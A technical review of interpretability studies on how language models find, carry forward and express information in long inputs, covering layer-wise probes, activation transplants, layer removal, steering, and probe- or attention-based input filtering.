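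A model can still choose the wrong key when a probe can read its list positions. In the 32,000-token versions, the probe read positions almost as well in the design with rotary encoding everywhere and some short-range layers as in the full-attention model, but the first got 57.4% on similar keys and the second got 82.6%.

Enouen and Galhotra cite theoretical work showing that models with rotary encoding can confuse different positions or different tokens in long texts. Restricting rotary encoding to short-range layers avoids very large distances, but gives less precise information about where an item is in the whole text. They predict that this loss of precision grows as the layers' window gets smaller relative to the text, but haven't yet tested it.

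### The limits of a fixed-size state

Recurrent models have a further problem, because their running state stays the same size however long the input gets. Hoang and colleagues state the limit for one head of a Mamba2 layer in the revised version of their paper. For any split of the text, a matrix can record the influence of each token before the split on each token after it. If the head's state has N coordinates and the coefficients it computed for this text stay fixed, the matrix has rank at most N. The head can therefore pass on at most N independent combinations of the earlier tokens, whether there are 300 earlier tokens or 4,000. An attention head has no such limit, because each later token can attend to the earlier ones in its own way.

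This limit should matter most when the question comes last, as it does in the location-probe studies. If the question comes first, the model can ignore almost everything else. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, put the question first to test whether limited capacity is the whole explanation. They gave two Mamba-2 models (8 and 7.3 billion parameters) a name to look up, followed by a phone book. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book got longer.

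Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. The state was the same size and the model had the same number to remember, so a lack of space can't explain the difference. The marker showed that the entry was important as soon as the model reached it, so the model didn't have to connect the entry with a name many hundreds of tokens earlier.

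To see how many layers that connection takes, Yarden and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to distinguish the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of other entries. The probes succeeded after one or two layers with the marker, but their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten without it. The gates, which control how strongly each token changes the running state, responded several layers later.

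Yarden and colleagues took the gate values for the ten digits of the target number from the prompt with the marker and inserted them into the prompt without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the marker, and most of the gain came from early and middle layers. Without the marker, the signal that the number mattered often reached the gates in these layers too late for them to store it. Simply scaling up the gates at these ten digits gave almost perfect accuracy.

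These results qualify the usual explanation for the low peaks in recurrent models. A model can fail to store an item because its state is full, or because the layers that identify the item as important are too deep in the network. The second cause applies less directly to Hoang and colleagues' prompts, where nothing marks the gold pair as important until the question at the end. The layer-by-layer probes for the 8-billion-parameter model used only 150-entry phone books, so they don't show whether the delay grows with length.

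### How current models handle the middle

Many of the models in the probing studies are small or several years old, and newer ones can do much better on simple lookups. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers questions about single facts anywhere in a long text with high accuracy, even when the text nearly fills the model's input limit. Long inputs therefore do not always make a model worse at retrieving facts from the middle of the text.

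Harder tests still reveal an effect of position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a grade-school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other text. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition, and the table shows the four newer models. The first two columns of figures give accuracy at 8,000 tokens, where the filler was other maths problems without answers. The last column compares the middle with the end at 64,000 tokens, where the filler problems came with worked solutions.

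| Model | End, 8,000 | Middle, 8,000 | Change from end to middle, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | +2 |

All four models lose far more accuracy in the middle at 8,000 tokens with one kind of filler than at 64,000 tokens with another. Even with the same filler, the loss doesn't reliably grow with length. With unanswered problems as filler, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens, 16 at 32,000 and 18 at 64,000. With 50 problems per condition, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the large losses are clear but the differences between lengths are uncertain.

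Competition from similar text fits these results better than length alone. Among the five older models, filler from encyclopaedia and news articles had almost no effect at 8,000 tokens. Even at 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash did about as well on problems in the middle as on those at the end with this filler, but with worked solutions as filler, its accuracy fell from 96% to 8%. The older models apparently often solved a filler problem instead of the intended one. Of their wrong answers to problems in the middle, 76% were the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end.

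Longer inputs cause larger losses for some models. With worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. With unrelated text as filler, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points at 8,000 tokens and about 30 at both 32,000 and 64,000.

This task tests reasoning, since the model has to solve the problem as well as find it. The problem itself is in the middle of the input, whereas in the probing studies the question comes at the end and refers to the gold item. However, when Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token prompts, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy for problems at the end. The models could solve the problems, so most of the failures seem to come from selecting the wrong part of the input.

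### Beyond 16,000 tokens

None of these studies measures a location probe's accuracy across layers on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. Qiao and colleagues used the longest inputs with a full curve, texts of 16,000 tokens, but they probed for content, in small models. The curves for location come from prompts of at most 100 key-value pairs or a few dozen documents, which are short by current standards.

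Running the model on long inputs is a bigger obstacle than storing its hidden states. Repeating the 110,000 prompts of Lu and colleagues at 100,000 tokens each would mean processing 11 billion tokens, although far fewer prompts would be enough for a rough curve. In a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits per vector, the last token's states take up only about 262 kilobytes per prompt, whatever its length. Outside researchers can't obtain the hidden states of closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all.

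Correct answers on long inputs don't reveal the curve's shape, because a model no longer needs the location once it has found the right fact. Failures would be more informative, and some occur in models with public weights. When worked solutions filled the rest of an 8,000-token prompt, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the maths problems placed at the end but only 4% of those placed in the middle. A location probe at each layer could show whether the model ever identifies the right problem, or whether its states already indicate the wrong one at the layer where probe accuracy peaks.

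## Does the model use what its middle layers hold?

A location probe can be right about prompts that the model answers wrongly, a pattern Lu and colleagues call "know but don't tell". They found that the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's generated answers at every position of the gold item, on both key-value retrieval and multi-document question answering. On key-value retrieval, the probe identified the right slot even on prompts where the model replied that the list didn't contain the information.

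A probe that is nearly always right must also be right on nearly all of the model's errors. On documents, where the probe makes mistakes too, the two accuracies give only a minimum. If the probe is right on a share p of prompts and the model on a share g, the probe locates the gold item on at least

(p − g) / (1 − g)

of the prompts that the model gets wrong. With p = 80% and g = 60%, that is half of them, and the true share could be anywhere from half to all.

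### Does a correct probe mean that the model knows?

The probe has an easier task than the model because it only picks one of 11 slots, while the model has to write a 36-character string without a mistake. If a value takes 24 tokens and the model copies each one correctly 99% of the time, only 79% of its values will be fully correct, even if it always finds the right pair. Some of the gap could therefore come from copying errors, which scoring only the first token would mostly remove. But copying errors can't explain replies that the information is missing.

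The 11 slots that Lu and colleagues used are also far apart, at positions 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 in a list of 100 pairs. A probe could be perfect if the hidden state placed the pair within four positions of its true one, but the model would still have up to nine candidates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this imprecision in the middle of lists, where the position signal often points to neighbouring items. A probe can therefore be near-perfect even if the model has found only the right part of the list and not the right pair. Even a rough location shows that the model has done much of the search, though. Nothing in a random list reveals which pair the question will ask about, so the last token can't contain the location unless the model has matched the key.

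The probe also has an advantage because it is trained on thousands of labelled prompts to read one particular signal, while the model gets no such training for this task. The probe can't learn to search the list, because it sees only a single vector, but it can learn to read a signal that the model's later layers don't respond to.

Lu and colleagues also chose the best layer after seeing the results, but with thousands of test prompts this would inflate the probe's accuracy by a point or two at most. Ding and Zhang avoided this bias in their study of cause-and-effect questions by choosing the layer on a separate set of questions, and still found a gap of about 50 points. Their probes at layers 8 and 16, chosen in advance, were over 91.9% accurate. A harder problem is that a probe at the best layer, such as layer 18, shows what was available there, but the model's answer also depends on what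 the remaining layers do with it.

Lu and colleagues concede that even a precise location isn't an answer. A fairer test would have the probe and the model predict the same thing.

### Probing for the answer on wrong prompts

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. In one task, the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and the model has to return the word for KEY1. In the other, the prompt assigns three words in turn to the same key, and the model has to return the first. Every answer is a single token from about 50 candidates, so chance accuracy is about 2% for both the probe and the model.

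The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Karim and colleagues trained and tested the content probes only on prompts where the model output the wrong candidate.

| Task | Filler after each word (tokens) | Model's accuracy | Probe at layer 18 | Probe at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| One key, three words | 256 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
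| One key, three words | 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

Probes read the answer much more accurately at the end of the model than in the middle, the reverse of the usual pattern for the answer's location. This fits the finding that Qwen2.5-3B switches from representing a pointer to representing the answer itself after layer 31, so a probe at layer 18 shouldn't find the answer yet.

The model's choice depends only on its final state. Karim and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to show that if a probe on that state gives more information about the correct word than the choice does, the state must contain information that the choice leaves out. The argument requires the probe and the choice to concern the same label, so it doesn't apply when the probe predicts a slot and the model writes a value.

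The question in both tasks concerns the first word, so the probe could succeed by reading which word came first, even if the model had not connected that word with the question. Varying which key the question asks about would rule this out.

### Replacing a hidden state

Transplanting a hidden state from one prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient) can test whether the model uses a signal in that state. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) designed donor and recipient prompts that show what the transplanted state contributes. They also trained a linear probe at every layer, so their results show where a signal is readable and where it affects the answer.

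In a simplified version, the donor prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and asks where the ball is. The recipient prompt puts Alice in the garden and Carol in the hall. It puts Bob in the kitchen, on the line that gave Alice's location in the donor. Kale and colleagues replace the last token's state in the recipient with the donor's. If the state carries the finished answer, the model should favour "office". If it carries the name Alice as a key for the next lookup, the model should favour "garden". If it carries a pointer to the line, the model should favour "kitchen". "Hall" is the baseline because none of the three possibilities predicts it.

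In Nemotron-H-8B, a hybrid with 52 layers, the probe can first read the name at layer 29. The transplanted name has its largest effect on the answer at the input to layer 40, the last attention layer. After that layer, the transplanted name no longer has an effect and the finished answer determines the output instead, but the probe can still read the name. In all twelve models that Kale and colleagues tested, the name stayed readable after its effect had fallen. A probe may therefore be reading information that the model has yet to use or has already used.

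The effect disappeared completely only in hybrid models with no later attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has many later attention layers, it fell by only about a quarter. The effect peaked at the input to layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, which matches where Enouen and Galhotra located the switch from pointer to answer in their transplant experiments.

The same experiment measures whether models use location. In Nemotron-H, the transplanted name multiplied the odds of its answer against the baseline by about 3.1 at its peak, and the line pointer by about 1.4. In Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer, both multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Location can matter as much as content in a transformer, while Nemotron-H, a hybrid, relies on it less. These figures come from lists of 17 artificial facts that require two lookups in a row, so the balance between location and content could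 differ for documents.

### A counting model

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output. They studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts shapes in simple images. The model divides each image into patches, each with its own token, and predicts the count from a separate summary token. Huang and Chang replaced the middle-layer state of the shape in a one-shape image with the state of the same shape from a two-shape image. The predicted count changed from one to two, although linear probes read the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, probes on the shapes' tokens were over 90% accurate, but transplanting those tokens had no effect.

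The summary token's probe accuracy also didn't match the effect of transplants. Accuracy reached about 90% by the middle layers, but transplants changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to the summary token in the middle layers, so the recipient image's own count could replace the transplanted one. In retrieval studies, a later attention layer could also restore the original location after a transplant, so a transplant with no effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the signal.

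The study used one small model and 20 pairs of images. But the result for the final layers follows partly from the architecture. The model's output depends only on the summary token, so information in the other tokens' final states can't affect the output, even if a probe can read it.

### Removing layers

Removing a layer tests whether the model depends on it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on key-value retrieval in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later layer had almost no effect. In the older LLaMA-1 7B, removing one of the first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 60 points, but removing certain middle layers, especially 8 and 10, also lowered it. Removing individual attention heads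 in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval is concentrated in the early layers, while the transplants place the lookup in Llama-3.1-8B around layer 16. These findings may be compatible, because a layer can be necessary for retrieval without doing any of the searching. When Zeng and colleagues removed the first three layers' linear attention from the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval accuracy fell to about zero. It returned to 100% when they replaced those layers with a simple linear map that processes each token separately. Such a map can't compare a question with a list, so for this task those layers only prepare the tokens for later ones.

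Removing a layer can also fail to reveal that the model uses it, because other layers may compensate. The table gives results from Zeng and colleagues for the layers that build the query in four Qwen3.5 models. The first column of figures shows retrieval accuracy without those layers, and the second shows how often transplanting their output made the model answer the donor's question.

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
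|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34 | 75 |

The query-building layers in Qwen3.5-27B determine nearly every answer when they are present, but the removal test alone would make them seem irrelevant because they have backups. The middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B could have similar backups.

Song and colleagues scored key-value retrieval by the probability the model gave the correct option, without having it write an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this method showed large losses only for the earliest layers, whereas scoring written answers also showed losses for middle and deep layers. Their retrieval results may therefore understate how much a model needs its later layers to turn a location into text.

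### Pushing along a probe's direction

A simpler intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state to see whether the answer changes. If adding a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the signal, because the best direction for detecting a label is often not the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two in three models, setting the strength of each steering direction so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference between the two classes' average states than those that worked best for probing. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

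An extreme example shows why. Suppose the first coordinate holds the slot (−1 or +1) plus the sum of 99 noise terms, and the other 99 coordinates each hold one of those terms. The best probe subtracts the other coordinates from the first, so its direction is (1, −1, …, −1), which has length 10. A push of length 1 along this direction moves the first coordinate by only 0.1, and the rest of the push changes the noise coordinates. A push of length 1 along the difference between the average states moves the first coordinate by 1.

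*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a partial remedy: restricting the probe to directions that strongly affect later layers. Steering with the restricted probes worked much better, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but steering over a range of layers affected the output.

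Steering the location poses another difficulty. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes could read five groups of facts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering had no effect there because the directions didn't line up with the output head. The direction for a slot number has no reason to line up with the output head either, since the slot number isn't part of the answer. Steering the location would have to work through a later attention layer, so it would have to be applied before the model looks up the answer.

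Null results are common for other labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways to choose a direction for answer correctness, none of which consistently improved the answers. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). These results show that an error a probe can detect is hard to correct by steering with a fixed vector, but the model may still use the information in some other way.

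### Causal questions and the answer format

Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave different impressions of whether the model uses the causal direction it encodes. Pushing the state along that direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Erasing the direction at layer 27 removed 96.3% of the difference between the model's predictions for paired questions that reverse cause and effect, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. The erasure test used only 30 pairs, but it suggests that the model does use the direction, even though pushing along it can't control the answer.

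In the third test, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole state at layer 27 with one from a matching question that agrees with common sense. This corrected 57.1% of the answers. But layer 27 is at the end of a 28-layer model, so the transplant may have carried over the other question's answer. With only two possible answers and 42 questions, 57.1% is also not clearly better than chance.

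Changing the answer format gave a much clearer result. On questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, Qwen2.5-7B gave the supported answer 26.3% of the time when it had to reply yes or no, and 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between A and B, one for each direction of cause and effect. The evidence in the prompt was the same, so the model can work out the direction but often fails to express it as yes or no. The two options may also have helped the model compare the directions, so the probe's success on the yes-or-no prompts is important to the argument.

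### Failures to find, carry forward and express

The model may answer incorrectly because it doesn't find the gold item, because it finds the item but loses the answer before the final state, or because it has the answer in the final state but outputs something else. The table lists the evidence that would distinguish these failures on prompts the model gets wrong.

| Failure | Location probe at its best layer | Content probe at the final layer | What should help |
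|---|---|---|---|
| To find | Fails | Fails | A transplant that supplies the location |
| To carry forward | Succeeds | Fails | A transplant that supplies the answer after the lookup |
| To express | Succeeds | Succeeds | A different answer format or output head |

Recurrent models seem to get questions about documents in the middle of the input wrong because they fail to find the documents, since even the best probes of Hoang and colleagues did little better than chance there. A failed linear probe doesn't prove this, though, and the models may fail before they read the question, if their running state never stored the document.

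The yes-or-no errors on causal questions are the clearest cases where the model holds the right answer but fails to express it. Many of the errors Karim and colleagues studied with 256 tokens of filler are probably of this kind too, because the final state still contained the right word. With 512 tokens, the probe missed that word on most errors, so more of them may be failures to find the word or carry it forward. Transplants from prompts with less distracting filler suggest where a wrong answer displaced the right one. Across three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the correct answer and late MLPs tended to corrupt it.

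With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right word every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. Repetition makes the word easier for the model to find, carry forward and choose, so we can't tell from the improvement which of these had failed.

Models can also fail after finding and stating the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model could reproduce all the relevant evidence exactly and still fail a long task whose short version they could solve. A content probe for the evidence would succeed on such prompts, but the model would fail in the reasoning that follows.

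The key-value retrieval errors that Lu and colleagues report are harder to classify. The near-perfect accuracy of the location probe rules out a complete failure to find the pair, but the probe only distinguishes widely spaced positions, so it can't show whether the model had identified the exact pair. If it had, the failure came later. A final-layer probe for the value's first digit, tested only on the examples the model got wrong, would then show whether the value had reached that layer.

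## Which layer should one read, and what is gained by reading the middle?

If you use a probe to monitor a model or find a passage, the late fall in accuracy matters only if you read the wrong layer. Reading an earlier layer takes no extra computation, because the model computes it anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, reading the peak layer instead of the final one helps a lot on documents but hardly at all on key-value retrieval. The best layer to read also varies with the model, the label and the data.

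### Two probes for truth

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* studies probes that separate true statements from false ones. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, and AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an error of 0. The table shows the best layer with 100,000 labelled statements and how much lower its error is than the last layer's.

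| Qwen2.5 model | Best layer | Share of depth | Gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

A gain of 0.085 means that the probe correctly orders eight or nine more of every 100 true-false pairs. The gain shrinks in larger models partly because there is less error to remove. With a more elaborate probe and a million labels, the error falls about threefold, from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. The gain from choosing the best layer shrinks more, almost fivefold.

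Probe accuracy for a related label peaks much earlier in other models. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a retired 68-year-old client should buy high-yield or treasury bonds. Marín added a correct or incorrect one-word answer to each question and trained a probe on that word's hidden state to predict whether the answer was correct.

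| Model | Peak accuracy | Share of depth | Final accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.85 | 35% | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 47% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 45% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.79 | 21% | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.74 | 41% | 0.62 | 0.12 |

These peaks are less certain than those of the Qwen2.5 probes. Marín divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. The standard deviation of peak accuracy across the parts was 0.05 to 0.09, close to the size of the drops. Each peak is also the highest accuracy among 16 to 40 layers. For a seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, probe accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, probably because the tokeniser split some answers into several tokens and the probe read the wrong one.

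The position of the probed token may explain part of the difference in depth. Marín read the answer word, whereas the Qwen2.5 probes read a formatting token after the statement. Attention has to carry the information to that later token, which takes more layers. The two studies also used different models and very different amounts of data, so this explanation is only a guess.

Even within one model family, the best layer also depends on the label. Probes for whether a prompt comes from a test peaked 96% and 97% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, while the truth probes peaked at 64% and 75%. In the 32B version, the truth probe peaked at layer 45 and the location probe for documents at layer 55. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers usually give better text embeddings, which is a good reason to include those layers in a search but doesn't identify the best one for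 a particular label.

### Choosing the layer on validation data

The highest score among many layers is partly luck, so researchers should use validation prompts to choose the layer and report its accuracy on test prompts.

Suppose one layer's true accuracy is 82% and another's is 80%, with independent errors. On 200 validation prompts, the worse layer scores higher about 30% of the time. If the researcher reports the higher of the two scores, the reported accuracy averages 82.8%, which is above either layer's true accuracy. Measuring the chosen layer on new prompts removes this bias. The researcher may still have chosen the worse layer, but its accuracy is only two points lower here, and with 2,000 validation prompts this mistake happens only about 5% of the time.

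The search doesn't have to include every layer. For the main results on Qwen2.5, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* tried only five depths: 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. Every best layer in the Qwen2.5 table is within five percentage points of one of these depths. The same grid would miss the peak at 21% that Marín found in StableLM-2, so a new label or model family needs a first search over a wider range of depths.

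### When does combining layers help?

A probe can also read every layer at once, by joining the layers' vectors into one long vector. With unlimited training data, the best such probe can't have a higher loss than the best single-layer probe, because it could give all the other layers a weight of zero. It can have a lower loss when the layers complement each other, for example when the probe can use one layer to subtract interference that hides the location in another.

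Merzouk and colleagues predicted how many tokens Qwen3-4B had left to write, and their probe on all layers had a lower error than any single-layer probe. The best single layers all had similar errors, so choosing among them more carefully wouldn't have closed the gap.

A location probe that combines all 32 layers overfits more easily than a single-layer probe when training data is limited, because it has more weights. With 11 positions and 4,096 numbers per layer, the combined probe has about 1.4 million weights, compared with 45,000 for one layer.

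For truth probes, the better choice can depend on the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* compares a single-layer probe on the last token with a probe that reads every layer at every token. With only 32 labels, the single-layer probe was better at every model size, by up to 0.28 in AUROC. The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher in the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models.

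The extra tokens may account for part of that lead. With 10,000 labels, a single-layer probe that learned to weight the last 64 tokens had an error 0.025 to 0.046 lower than one that used only the last token. A fair test of combining layers would use the same token for both probes. When probing for location, this test would be most informative on documents, since many single-layer probes are already close to 100% accuracy on key-value retrieval.

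### Selecting tokens by their attention scores

If an early layer already shows which parts of a long input matter, the model can stop there, discard the other parts and answer from a shorter prompt. *ILRe* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with attention scores, without training a probe. It processes the long text only up to one chosen layer. Below that layer, each token attends only to the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

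At the chosen layer, they calculate how strongly the question's tokens attend to each token of the text, and keep each text token's highest score across all heads and question tokens. They then pool neighbouring scores in 48 ways, so that the selection includes whole phrases as well as single words. The full model answers the question from the selected tokens (4,000 in the main test).

Liang and colleagues chose the layer by measuring how much of the relevant text each layer's scores recovered in a simple retrieval task, then taking the earliest layer among those with the best result. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted to million-token inputs, this was layer 3 of 32, much earlier than the layer where a typical location probe is most accurate.

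On RULER, a set of mostly synthetic long-text tasks, the method raised this model's score from 76.7 to 84.2 at 64,000 tokens and from 70.2 to 84.0 at 128,000. At a million tokens, the full input didn't fit into memory, but the model scored 79.8 with the method. Qwen3-32B already scored 93.7 on full inputs of 32,000 tokens, and the method lowered that to 89.7.

Results were also mixed on LongBench, which includes question answering, summarisation and programming. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.4 using layer 3 and 46.3 using layer 11, compared with 45.3 for the full text. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.7 using layer 5 and 45.1 using layer 9, both below its full-text score of 49.0. In both models, the layer that did best on the simple retrieval task was not the best on LongBench. Validation prompts should therefore resemble the prompts the system will receive.

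The savings are large on very long inputs. Liang and colleagues processed a million tokens in less than half a minute on one Huawei Ascend 910B processor, which they estimate is 180 times faster than a full pass. They extrapolated that figure because they could time full passes only up to 256,000 tokens. The first pass also stores full-length keys for just one layer, whereas an ordinary pass through a 32-layer model stores keys and values for all 32. They estimate that this reduces the memory for stored keys and values to about 1/64.

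These gains don't show that the final layer had lost information. The model answers a shorter prompt with less competing text, so its score could improve even if a probe on the original prompt were perfect at the final layer. Liang and colleagues found that attention in early layers recovered more of the relevant text than in later layers. But attention scores measure where a head reads from, not what the last token's state contains. A later layer may attend less to a passage because an earlier layer has already moved the passage's content to the question's tokens.

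Performance also depends heavily on how the method turns scores into a selection. With the same layer but only one kind of pooling, the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 84.0 to 65.6. On a subtask that requires copying a longer string, the score fell from 100 to 0.

### Discarding chunks with an early probe

*END* (Early Noise Dropping; Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained probe to filter the input. It splits the input into chunks, attaches the question to each, and runs the chunks separately through the early layers. At layer 13, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state scores how likely each chunk is to help answer the question. *END* then joins the top 30% of chunks and runs the whole model on them. Each dataset has its own probe, trained on 1,000 questions.

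The table compares scores with all chunks and with the selected ones. In the password task, the model must find the password for an item described by five attributes, while 12 other chunks contain passwords for items that share four of them. The password task is scored by accuracy, and the two question-answering datasets are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Passwords | Natural Questions, easy | Natural Questions, hard | TriviaQA |
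|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 → 68 | 69.4 → 69.8 | 58.2 → 61.5 | 37.8 → 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 → 79 | 70.2 → 67.8 | 55.4 → 59.1 | 35.7 → 36.9 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 25 → 78 | 61.8 → 57.5 | 48.6 → 47.9 | 35.6 → 37.2 |

Filtering helps a lot when the other chunks are nearly identical to the right one. On ordinary questions, it improved five of the nine scores and lowered four. Mistral lost 4.2 points on the easy questions even though the filter almost always kept the right chunk, so some of the discarded text may have been useful. On passwords, the probe-based filter kept the right chunk 99% of the time in all three models, but the models still gave many wrong answers.

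The probe seems to detect whether a chunk matches the question. When Jin and colleagues left the question out, the right chunk was in the top 30% only 25% to 36% of the time, which is close to chance. A probe trained on one of the two question-answering datasets recovered about 90% of the right chunks on the other, though its performance was less stable.

One can instead ask the model directly whether each chunk contains the answer, without using a probe. On passwords, this gave higher final accuracy than the probe for Qwen2.5 (89%) and Mistral (90%) but much lower accuracy for Llama-3 (20%). It also requires running every chunk through all the layers.

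The early probe saves time only when the input is long enough. With ten chunks, it raised Llama-3-8B's time from 1.23 to 1.48 seconds at 4,000 tokens, but cut it from 6.2 to 3.1 seconds at 32,000. For Llama-3-70B, it saved time even at 4,000 tokens, cutting it from 6.4 to 5.0 seconds.

In both Llama models, the probe's performance levelled off between layers 10 and 15, although one has 32 layers and the other 80. A researcher who chose a layer in the larger model at the same fraction of its depth as in the smaller one would therefore run many more layers than necessary. For the truth probes, however, the best layer was at a roughly constant fraction of depth. The results differ partly because the best layer is the one with the highest accuracy, while a filter needs only the earliest layer that is accurate enough.

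Here too, answers improve because text is removed, which doesn't show a loss at the final layer. A filter based on a final-layer probe might keep the same chunks. Layer 13 would still be better, because the first pass can then skip the remaining 19 layers of Llama-3-8B. Testing for a loss would require running the same filter with probes on both layers and comparing how often each keeps the right chunk.

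### Feeding a location back to the model

Early Noise Dropping already uses a probe's predictions when answering, but its probe evaluates one chunk at a time. A location probe would instead predict which slot holds the answer from a single pass over the complete prompt. The system could then give the model only the documents in the most likely slots. Hoang and colleagues say they haven't tried using their probes this way.

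In such a system, the choice of layer could determine whether the method helps. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions correctly from 13 documents, 75% when it sees only the gold document, and 20% when it sees only a wrong one. If the system keeps only the document the probe picks, the probe must be right on at least 64% of prompts to avoid making answers worse. In the revised version of Hoang and colleagues' study, the document probe for Llama-3.1-8B is 75.8% accurate at its peak and 51.9% at the final layer. With the assumed answer rates, reading the peak layer would raise the model's accuracy to 61.7%, while reading the final layer would lower it to 48.5%.

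The real gain could be smaller, because the probe may succeed mostly on questions that the model already answers correctly. Keeping the three most likely documents would reduce the chance that the system discards the gold one, but it would also leave some distractors in.

Alternatively, the system could keep the full text and mark the predicted item, as Yarden and colleagues did with phone book entries. Their marker was always in the right place, though, and a misplaced one could mislead the model.

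A location probe is also less flexible than the two existing methods. It has a fixed number of slots, so a probe trained on 13 documents can't handle 20, and it needs prompts with known gold positions for training. Jin and colleagues' probe works with any number of chunks, and Liang and colleagues' attention scores need labelled examples only to choose the layer. The location probe would have the advantage of reading a state in which the model has already compared all the documents with the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first pass could stop at layer 15 of 32, where probe accuracy peaks. The method would then need a little less than half the compute of a full pass, plus a short second pass over the selected documents.
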